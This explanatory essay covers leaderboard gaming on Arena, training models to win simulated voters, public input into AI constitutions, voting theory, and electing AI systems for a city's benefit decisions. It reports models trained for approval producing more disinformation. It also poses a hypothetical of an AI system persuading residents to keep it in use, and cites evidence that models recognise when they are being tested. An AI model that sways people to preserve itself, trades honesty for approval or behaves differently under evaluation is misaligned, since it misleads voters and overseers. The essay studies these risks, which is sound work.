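*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used Arena's public ranking between January 2024 and April 2025. Some developers tested several unreleased versions of a system under invented names, saw how each scored and published only the version they preferred. To identify these versions, the researchers collected thousands of Arena comparisons in which they asked the anonymous systems who had made them. They found 27 versions from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, ten from Google over three months, and none from universities. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes competing systems, as they acknowledge in the paper.

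Publishing only the best of several scores makes a developer look better even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose ten people each toss a fair coin 100 times. Each can expect 50 heads, but the highest of the ten totals will be nearly 58 on average. If the winner tosses her coin another 100 times, she can again expect 50.

Luck also affects Arena's scores, because they depend on which visitors happen to vote and what they ask. With 3,000 votes, a score is typically off by about 6 points, so the best of ten identical systems will score about 10 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other systems ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was within normal statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer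 allowed to choose which score to publish would still choose the higher one.

The two sides disagree much more about the total gain from private testing:

| Estimate | Versions tested | Were the versions identical? | Gain in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | No | About 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, detailed simulation | 20 | No | About 50 |
| Singh and colleagues, luck only | 50 | Yes | About 18 |
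| Arena, luck only | 50 | Yes | About 11 |

The 100-point figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed simulation, which found half the gain from twice as many versions. Even 50 points would be a lot, because when Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other systems ranked between them. Arena objects that the two largest estimates depend on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the versions differed. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, adds that real differences between versions are not a problem, because one purpose of a ranking is to help developers find their best model.

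Suppose a developer has ten versions whose true scores typically differ from their average by 20 points. After 3,000 votes on each, the highest score will be about 32 points above that average. Roughly 3 of those points are luck and would disappear with fresh votes. The other 29 reflect the version's real ability to win votes.

Whether those 29 points reflect better work depends on why the versions differ. Late versions of one model may have similar abilities but differ in manner. If differences in manner affect the scores twice as much as differences in accuracy, and the two are unrelated, about four-fifths of the real gain will come from manner. More votes would only confirm that visitors like that manner. Arena's operators defended the practice in a statement quoted by The Decoder, saying that if testing helps developers fit their models to millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive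 thing". This is true if people would still hold those preferences when well informed.

Developers also learn from the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received less than a third. Arena says any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they build more.

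To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different shares of Arena data. The copy trained with none won 23.5 per cent of comparisons against a rival on a set of Arena's harder questions, while the copy trained with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. The second copy did no better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scoring 65.9 per cent against the first copy's 66.5. This suggests that a developer can train for Arena's questions without improving a model's general knowledge. Arena points out that an AI judge, rather than people, decided the comparisons, so the result does not measure how many human votes such training would win.

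### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, but users who tried it were puzzled because it seemed worse than systems ranked below it. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may be because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which users did not have.

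Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to its ranking. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it entered was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta acted like a candidate who campaigns in person and then sends somebody else to do the job, although in this case the voters could check within days.

Arena has since changed its rules. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a developer that publishes a score shortly before releasing a model to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. A score from private testing stays marked as preliminary until enough people have voted after the public release, which should remove most of the luck from the score.

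Developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private tests, for example to three versions at a time. Without those changes, a developer can test many versions and choose the one with the most appealing manner, as long as it then releases that version.

### Training on simulated voters

In the cases so far, developers kept most details private. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) published the results of training two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media.

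In the election task, a model read the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and wrote two campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, read both, commented on them and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the statement most of them preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new candidates and used GPT-4o to look for disinformation and populist rhetoric, such as language that sets the people against a dangerous enemy.

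| Model and training | Share of votes against its untrained version | Statements with disinformation, before and after | Statements with populist rhetoric, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, votes only | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, votes and comments | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Qwen, votes only | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, votes and comments | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |

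El and Zou report in their summary that a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, but those figures come from different models. Llama gained the 4.9 points, with 26.2 per cent more disinformation and 8.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. Qwen had the 22.3 and 12.5 per cent increases but gained only 2.4 points. The increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric are relative. In absolute terms, training added between one and two statements with disinformation per hundred.

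Both models changed in the same direction under both methods, although El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. The models learned to write what the simulated voters liked, which included slightly more falsehood, though nobody rewarded false statements as such. But approval and honesty did not always conflict. When El and Zou trained Llama to write popular social media posts about news stories, its posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Qwen's posts also became more popular, but the share with disinformation rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 per cent.

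The simulated voters chose between statements without seeing the candidate's biography, so they had no way to catch an invented claim. In a real campaign, opponents and journalists look for false claims, and a politician caught lying may lose votes. El and Zou's experiment therefore shows what a model can learn when voters never discover the truth. One language model simulating twenty people is also a poor substitute for an electorate. It may respond to phrases that real voters would ignore, and it has no party loyalty unless its instructions supply one.

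El and Zou tested one of their sales models on people, who compared two descriptions of the same product. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), people said the trained model's version would make them more likely to buy. So a model can become more persuasive to humans by practising on simulated ones. The test does not show that false claims caused this preference, since only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, compared with 2.3 per cent before training.

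A persuasive AI system could influence the vote on whether to keep it. Suppose residents ask the city's current system about the vote, and 51 per cent of them prefer its rival. If its answers win over two voters in a hundred, it stays in use. As with flattery, this could happen without the system intending it, if its developer trained it on which conversations leave residents wanting to keep it. El and Zou's result is only indirect evidence of this danger, because a choice between two advertisements is easier to influence than a decision about which system should handle benefit claims.

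### A system that won votes with a better rule

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had earlier trained a system to win majority votes, with much better results. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, used a game for four players. In each round, every player received some coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a referee divided it among the players. In most groups, one player started each round with more coins than each of the others.

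If the referee divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, so each player does best by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in. If the referee pays players in proportion to what they put in, everyone has a reason to contribute, but the rich player stays far ahead.

Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then trained an AI referee to win the votes of these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under another, then voted on which to use for a last set of rounds. The players earned real money throughout.

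The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal shares and 60.8 per cent against payment in proportion to contributions. Its closest rival paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so a poor player who gave 2 coins out of 2 counted as more generous than a rich one who gave 5 out of 10. The AI's rule won 54.5 per cent of votes against this rule, although the two were about equally popular in the most unequal groups. It also won 63.3 per cent against human referees whom the researchers had trained and paid for each vote they won.

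The AI had arrived at a version of that closest rival that penalized freeloaders by giving them almost nothing back unless they contributed about half of their coins. Compared with the other rules, it struck a good balance between the group's total earnings and equality. Neither measure depends on the vote, so the rule had merits besides its popularity.

Favouring the majority did not win the vote for a second AI referee, which Koster and colleagues trained on simulated players who cared only about maximising their own earnings. In unequal groups, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who together had enough votes to win. But when real people played, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out. Across all groups, 57.2 per cent voted for the original AI's rule instead. The poorer players might well have liked the second referee's rule if they had read a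 description of it without playing under it.

Players tried each rule for ten rounds before voting, whereas GPT-4o's users clicked on a single answer without that kind of experience. In every round, players saw what each person had contributed and received, and a bad rule cost them money before they voted. The AI could change how it divided the fund but could not talk to the players, so it could not flatter them or lie about its record. A city could copy part of this process by trying two systems for several months each and publishing the results before residents vote.

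The relationship between the majority and the minority would be harder to copy. Everyone the rule affected was a player with a vote, and the three poorer players needed the rich one's coins. If she had been unable to withhold them, a system trained only to win a majority could have taken everything she had. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest building protections for minorities into what the system learns to maximise. Housing benefit claimants are in a weaker position than the rich player because they have nothing to withhold from a majority that treats them badly.

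## What do people choose when they vote on an AI system's rules?

People who vote on rules for AI mostly ask for honesty, impartiality and clear answers. They agree on most points, but less so on political and sexual content. The largest developers have asked for the public's views but kept the final decision for themselves.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public involvement in AI, asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. Anyone who had voted on 30 statements could add new ones. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). The researchers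 cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought irrelevant.

A statement needed more than a simple majority to become a rule. Software sorted the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed. They call the result group-aware consensus, and they kept statements that scored about 0.72 or higher.

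Suppose the participants form two groups, one with 80 per cent of the people and the other with 20 per cent. A statement supported by 98 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one has 90 per cent support overall, but it scores 0.98 × 0.60, or 0.59, and fails. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. Huang and colleagues chose the exact cut-off only so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

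Few statements divided people sharply. On the median statement, the gap between "agree" and "disagree" was 75 percentage points.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, which drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public put more weight on objectivity and showing all sides of an issue. It also wanted answers that were easy to understand and suited people with disabilities, whereas Anthropic's constitution discouraged discrimination but did not specifically address accessibility. More than half of the public's rules encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on avoiding bad behaviour.

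Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's rules scored about as well as the one trained on Anthropic's, with 72.3 per cent against 72.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 85.6 per cent against 85.2 on school mathematics. People who talked to both found no clear difference in helpfulness. They may have slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness, but that score has two contradictory labels in the paper.

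The model trained on the public's rules relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, including disability. It was also more likely to answer some contentious factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists know the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

On political questions, the model with the public's rules gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions, from the very liberal to the very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. That would fit the participants' request for an impartial chatbot, and a developer who copied the public's opinions into a model would be ignoring that request.

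These results are only indirect evidence that the vote changed the model as voters intended, because the researchers had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution. They also made many choices on the voters' behalf. They merged similar statements, reworded each one as an instruction, and dropped the suggestion that AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way to do so.

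### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. They did not read OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec. OpenAI also had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

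People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed with them mostly on what the model should be willing to say about politics, sex and violence, and on how it should criticise pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI had trained that model on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI also chose the topics and, according to its follow-up, the prompts covered principles that people could plausibly see as subjective, such as presenting any point on the spectrum of opinion and not responding with erotica or gore. The survey therefore provides little evidence of whether people accept the rest of the document.

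Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the survey, describes three of the outcomes:

- OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns, as long as the content does not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.
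- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- It deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported this and OpenAI had intended to allow it, but the company said it needed more research and better safeguards first.

OpenAI's refusal of tailored political content could be seen as overruling the public or as declining to pander to it. Participants judged one answer at a time, and OpenAI says the study did not ask them to consider effects on society such as mass political persuasion. Someone who sees nothing wrong with one tailored leaflet might object to ten million of them. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds.

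### The Inclusive.AI trials

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues tested whether the voting method made a difference. They asked 114 Americans to consider GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed the description with an AI system and then with one another on a platform called Inclusive.AI. They then voted by dividing tokens among four options for improving such descriptions.

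The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two voting methods. In weighted voting, each token is worth one vote. In quadratic voting, the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens, so 4 tokens give 2 votes and 16 give 4. Within each method, some participants received equal numbers of tokens, while others were in groups where a fifth of the people held 80 per cent of the tokens.

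Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of holding more tokens, because a person's votes equal the square root of the tokens they spend. If two people with 400 tokens each spend them all on one option, and eight people with 25 each spend them all on another, the two win a token-weighted vote by 800 to 200. In a quadratic vote, the two have 20 votes each and the eight have 5 each, so the sides tie at 40.

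People wanted much the same things under all four arrangements. On average, they gave 33 to 43 per cent of their tokens to providing more specific facts and 24 to 31 per cent to analysing the speakers' emotions. Adding a way for users to give feedback came third, and keeping the current model came last. These averages show how individuals divided their tokens, so they don't measure how much the people with the most tokens could have changed the final count. With only 26 to 30 people in each group, the trial could also have missed modest differences.

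The method had a clearer effect on how people felt about the vote. People with equal tokens rated the vote higher on political equality, and quadratic voting made people less worried about an unexpected outcome.

Sharma and colleagues also interviewed ten journalists, who criticised GPT-4's description for missing the drama of the debate. The public cared more about factual clarity and neutrality. These preferences don't fit the idea that voters always prefer entertainment and experts always prefer accuracy. Some participants doubted that anyone would act on their votes. Their doubt was reasonable because the university researchers running the trial did not control GPT-4.

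### Who has the final say?

CIP later built a tool that lets any community write a constitution for its own chatbot. CIP's *Community Models* describes how the tool was used by Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian social media influencers and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The former prisoners wanted a chatbot that would always tell them to speak to a lawyer before a parole officer. They knew that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear, a risk that outside experts might easily have missed.

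All three communities finished their constitutions, but their members hardly used the chatbots. Anyone who wanted a different answer could give ChatGPT different instructions. CIP concluded that collective rules are most useful for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as a hospital's system for deciding which patients to treat first or a city's system for deciding benefit claims.

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept control of their main specifications. Anthropic published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in January 2026, with contributions from staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe it as an account of Anthropic's own intentions for how Claude should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback as one of several sources of changes and says that staff from across the company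 approve the final text.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | Who decided what happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Voted on one another's statements | Anthropic and CIP researchers, who trained an experimental model |
| OpenAI's survey | More than 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked possible answers | OpenAI staff |
| Inclusive.AI | 114 Americans | Divided tokens among four options | University researchers, who did not control the model |
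| Community Models | Three communities | Voted on one another's principles | The communities, whose rules shaped their own chatbots |

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, criticises Anthropic for putting itself at the top of the order of authority in Claude's constitution. It argues that such a thorough document makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. One example is whether armed forces should use AI to identify bombing targets, a question it says only public institutions can decide.

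*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote in their own words for an AI system. The instructions averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. The paper therefore treats the instructions as the first preferences that came to mind, which may differ from what people would want after longer thought.

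In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), an AI system interviews each person about her opinions, one question at a time, then promises to do its best to represent her. An interview can reveal reasons that a vote would miss, but the person needs some way to check what the system later says on her behalf.

### How the counting rule can change the winner

Suppose the city asks 100 residents what its system should do when a claimant's papers are incomplete. A cautious system would refuse the claim, a balanced one would ask for the missing document, and a permissive one would pay first and check later. The residents rank the options as follows.

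| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Cautious | Balanced | Permissive |
| 35 | Permissive | Balanced | Cautious |
| 25 | Balanced | Permissive | Cautious |

Each option wins under one common voting rule:

- Under plurality, the option with the most first choices wins. Cautious wins with 40.
- In a runoff, the top two options go to a second round. Balanced drops out, its 25 supporters move to permissive, and permissive beats cautious by 60 to 40.
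- In pairwise comparison, an option wins if it would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. Balanced beats cautious by 60 to 40 and permissive by 65 to 35.

A city official could truthfully announce any of the three as the people's choice. Cautious has the weakest claim, since 60 of the 100 voters rank it last. It wins under plurality only because those 60 split their votes between balanced and permissive. If permissive had not been on the ballot, balanced would have beaten cautious by 60 to 40, so whoever chooses the options can also affect the result.

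The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies his theorem to training AI on human feedback. It concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Arrow showed that no such rule can always meet four conditions:

- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
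- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- The collective ranking is consistent, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
- No single voter always gets her way.

Plurality breaks the second condition in the city's vote, because adding permissive to the ballot changes the order of the other two. Pairwise comparison can break the third. Suppose a third of voters rank the options cautious, balanced, permissive, another third rank them balanced, permissive, cautious, and the rest rank them permissive, cautious, balanced. Two-thirds then prefer cautious to balanced, two-thirds balanced to permissive, and two-thirds permissive to cautious, so whichever option the city chooses, most voters prefer another.

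Arrow's theorem applies only when there are three or more options, so it does not affect a choice between two systems. Even with more options, pairwise comparison gives a consistent result when voters see the options as points on one scale and prefer those nearest to their own position. The 100 residents do this, since none of them ranks "balanced" last. The theorem therefore does not mean that every vote goes wrong, or that all voting rules are equally bad. It also does not favour leaving the decision to a company, because a committee of experts that has to combine its members' rankings faces the same problem. Mishra recommends that developers at least publish the voting rule they use.

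Mishra also applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen about choices that ought to be private. Suppose Ann and Ben share an AI assistant that can tell crude jokes to one of them or to neither. Ann would prefer that nobody hear them, but she would rather put up with them herself than let Ben enjoy them. Ben's first choice is for Ann to hear them, his second is to hear them himself, and his last is for nobody to hear them.

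If Ann and Ben each decide what they hear, "nobody" beats "Ann" and "Ben" beats "nobody". But both prefer "Ann" to "Ben", so each of the three options loses to another. Sen proved that no method of collective choice can always respect both unanimous preferences and the private decisions of even two people.

Mishra concludes that democratic training on human feedback cannot align one system with everyone, and that developers should build systems for particular groups. The jokes suggest a less drastic answer, which is to let Ann and Ben each choose their own settings and ignore what each thinks of the other's. OpenAI's Model Spec partly works this way, with a small set of fixed rules and many defaults that users can change. A benefit system can leave fewer choices to its users, because a claimant can't be allowed to choose how strictly it checks her papers.

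### A jury of simulated voters

Developers who train a model on many people's feedback are using a voting rule, whether or not they meant to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that the standard method in effect uses the Borda count, which gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, the balanced option gets 125 points in the city's vote, the permissive option 95 and the cautious option 80.

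Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes making the vote explicit and easy to inspect. The method has three stages:

1. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to build a small model of each person's preferences.
2. When somebody asks the AI system a question, it drafts several answers. A jury of the personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees.
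3. From time to time, the developer recruits new people and adds their models to the jury, so that it keeps up as society's values change.

Adding a juror takes little extra work because all the personal models share the same few components and differ only in each one's weight. In Freedman's demonstration, the components were six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The personal models ranked pairs of answers correctly 86 to 91 per cent of the time.

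The jurors in the demonstration were simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose values Freedman set by hand. They voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all 30 jurors came from one century, four voting rules chose the same answer in seven cases out of nine. When the jury mixed all three centuries, the rules agreed only about witchcraft.

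On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury usually chose the sixteenth century's favourite answer under plurality and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. It usually chose the twentieth century's favourite under the Borda count and a form of pairwise comparison. The twentieth-century jurors' values lay between the other two groups', so their answer was a compromise, like the balanced option in the city's vote. A compromise can be many people's second choice and still do badly under rules that focus on first choices.

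Freedman also worked out how far a jury could lag behind the public. Suppose values shift by at most δ in each period, and the jury contains equal numbers of people recruited in each of the last ω periods. This lag then adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the public's. With five periods, that is 2δ. A jury recruited entirely in the current period has no lag, but it is smaller and so more likely to be unrepresentative by chance. Errors in the personal models add to the distance in either case.

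The jurors were invented, so the demonstration cannot show how often the voting rule would matter with real people. Freedman argues that a varied jury would be harder for an AI system to exploit than a single model of what people like, since a flaw in one juror's model would not affect the others. This is plausible for flaws that differ between jurors, but if most of the people being modeled prefer long or flattering answers, most of the jurors will too.

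### Is following the voters a fault or the purpose?

If residents vote that the city's system should refuse incomplete claims, and would vote the same way after hearing all the arguments, a system that follows them is not pandering. If the majority voted that a claimant earning £900 a month earns £1,200, following them would be a mistake. Rules about values are harder to judge because no test can show that the voters were wrong.

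Steingrüber and Baum divide the arguments for letting the public set such rules into two kinds. Instrumental arguments hold that public participation leads to better rules. People may know what is good for them better than experts do, and members of a group that experts overlook are likely to consider that group's interests. They add that supporters still have to account for cases where people seem to vote against their own interests, and to compare public votes with the best expert methods. The former prisoners' rule about lawyers reflects knowledge that experts may lack, but most voters in a general election would not have the direct experience that produced it.

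According to non-instrumental arguments, imposing rules on people without giving them a say is wrong even if the rules are good. Reasonable people disagree about values, so nobody can justify a set of rules by showing that they are right. Supporters of democratic alignment hope that a fair vote can justify the rules in a different way.

Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer objects to it. A shopper who can easily use another assistant, or go to the shop, is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food, but she is coerced if everyone has to shop through that assistant. By this test, someone whose benefit claim is handled by an AI system has a much stronger case for a say in its rules than a ChatGPT user, because she can't take her claim to another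 system. CIP reached a similar conclusion after seeing how little people used their communities' chatbots.

However, a vote may not be enough to justify the coercion. Somebody has to choose the voting rule and decide who can vote, and people can reasonably reject those choices too. Voters who disagree deeply may also approve only rules that are too vague to settle anything. CIP found that people readily agree that an AI system should "be fair" but find it much harder to say what that means in practice.

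Experts might be able to justify a rule despite moral disagreement. Steingrüber and Baum describe a proposal by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord to weight each moral theory by how likely it is to be true. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the true theory rates refusing incomplete claims as slightly good (+1), and a 40 per cent chance that it rates refusing them as very bad (−5). The expected value is 0.6 − 2.0, or −1.4, so by this method the city should not refuse them. But another expert might choose different probabilities, and a claimant or taxpayer could ask why the first expert's should count.

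In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that a fair process can still produce bad rules. Majorities have often supported discrimination, and many harmful views remain common. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They want developers to train AI to be competent, factually accurate, honest and respectful of the law, whatever the public prefers. People's values could shape its behaviour only where these requirements are met, for example in how it balances economic growth against conservation.

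Critics reply that the floor comes from one culture, so experts who impose it are not neutral either. Kazeev and Phan accept that their choice of standards comes from a particular tradition, but they argue that each standard can be tested without relying on popularity. Statements can be checked against the facts, and advice can be judged by whether it worked.

That defence is convincing for accuracy, where a vote would add nothing. It is weaker for disputes about values, because minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness often don't settle them. A system could meet all three standards whether it refused incomplete claims, asked for the missing documents or paid first. Experts have no external test for choosing among these options, so voters' preferences are a reason for the choice here rather than a source of error.

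### Minorities and people without a vote

The floor also gives minorities limited protection. Kazeev and Phan report that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. An AI system in one of those countries could apply the law accurately and honestly while helping to persecute people. Kazeev and Phan say that respect for the law means predictable and even-handed rules, not obedience to every statute. But a law that persecutes people can be predictable too, and ruling it out requires a principle about people's rights, which a neutral test cannot supply.

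Collective Constitutional AI offers some evidence that a majority can look after a minority. Its participants asked for answers that suit disabled people, and the resulting model showed less bias about disability. Group-aware consensus is a further safeguard, since a rule fails if any group mostly rejects it.

But group-aware consensus protects only groups that are large and distinctive enough for the software to find, and it found only two among 1,002 people. It can also work against a minority that needs a new rule. Suppose 4 per cent of a city's residents claim housing benefit, and all of them want the system to ask for missing documents. If 60 per cent of the other residents disagree, the proposal gets about 42 per cent of the vote and fails. It would also fail under group-aware consensus, because the residents who oppose it could block it.

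Many people affected by AI never get a vote. Anthropic and CIP excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because early trials without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed a large part of the public. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English. People who don't use chatbots may still have a claim decided by one, and they may be the least able to notice or challenge a mistake.

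Future generations can't vote either. Freedman imagines that researchers had built advanced AI in 1956 and aligned it with the values of their time. If people had relied on it as widely as they now rely on chatbots, its values could have held back later moral change. Updating the jury would let later generations take part once they were old enough, but they would still inherit any choices by earlier voters that had become hard to reverse.

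## Which voting arrangements favour competence and alignment over popularity?

A competence test that candidates must pass before they reach the ballot has the strongest case in theory, because it limits the damage when popularity misleads voters. There is more evidence on a milder arrangement, official reviews of judges. Judges seem to lose votes because of bad reviews, but seldom their jobs.

### How an AI candidate differs from a judge

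The city can run its test claims on every candidate and then freeze the winner. The developer hands over the system's files, and the city publishes a short code computed from them, which stops matching if anybody alters a file. A frozen system cannot become friendlier as the next vote approaches. But benefit law changes, and security flaws need fixing, so the city would have to allow some updates and repeat the test after each one.

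Without a freeze on retraining, a good record is a weaker reason to re-elect an AI system than to re-elect a judge, because the retrained system may have little in common with the one residents liked except its name.

Developers can tailor a system to its electorate far more closely than a candidate can tailor her personality. Freedman cites research by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons between answers were enough to estimate one person's preferences. That makes it easy to represent many people's values in a system, but a developer could use the same technique to work out how to please each voter.

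AI systems are also easy to copy. If System C's developer enters two nearly identical versions, the two can split C's supporters and let System B win under plurality, much as the cautious option won the city's vote on incomplete papers. Freedman's demonstration mainly uses instant runoff because near-duplicates do not change the result. When one version of C is eliminated, its supporters' votes move to the other.

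An AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A system that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it, but the city could reduce the risk by having each candidate decide real incoming claims for a month while staff make the decisions that count. It could also keep checking the winner's error rate after the vote.

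### Screening before the ballot

Suppose many developers offer the city a system, and the systems' accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 correct decisions per 100 claims. If five of them go on the ballot, the most popular will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in popularity. Its expected accuracy, in standard deviations above the mean, is 1.16 times the correlation between votes and accuracy. With a correlation of 0.3, the winner is on average 0.35 standard deviations more accurate than the mean, or nearly 2 more correct decisions per 100. If flattery wins votes and the correlation is −0.2, the winner is on average 0.23 standard deviations less accurate than the mean.

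Suppose the city first runs a test that correlates 0.6 with quality and rejects the bottom half of scorers. The top half of a large field averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean on the test, so its expected quality is 0.6 × 0.80, or 0.48 standard deviations above the mean. The city could then draw lots among the systems that passed, or let residents vote on five of them.

| Procedure | Gain if votes correlate 0.3 with quality | Gain if votes correlate −0.2 with quality |
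|---|---|---|
| Vote among five untested systems | +0.35 | −0.23 |
| Test, then draw lots | +0.48 | +0.48 |
| Test, then vote among five that passed | +0.75 | +0.30 |

Even when votes mislead, the test turns an expected loss into a gain, though residents would then do better to draw lots than to vote. These figures assume that quality, votes and test scores follow normal distributions, that the candidates are independent of one another, and that the test's errors are unrelated to popularity. Five versions of one model would not be independent, and residents would have less to gain or lose by choosing among them. If the test gave marks for a confident manner, its errors would no longer be unrelated to popularity.

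The reason to vote is that residents may care about things the test does not measure, such as whether a system asks for missing documents. If only accuracy mattered, the city should install the top scorer without a vote. Choosing the top scorer out of ten systems would gain 0.92.

Nominating commissions screen judges in a similar way. Judges chosen through commissions did better on citations than those who won partisan elections. Gordon describes research on Kansas trial courts that found more moderate judges and less variation in sentencing in districts that use commissions, though those judges' values may differ from local people's. Commissions usually send their shortlist to a governor, so their record is only indirect evidence about screening followed by a popular vote.

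Mexico combined screening with popular election when it chose judges in 2025, but applicants faced little screening. Michael Nelson told Judicature International that under the old career system, lawyers took competitive exams and needed about 15 years' experience to become federal judges. Applicants in 2025 instead submitted documents such as a CV, a statement of purpose and personal references.

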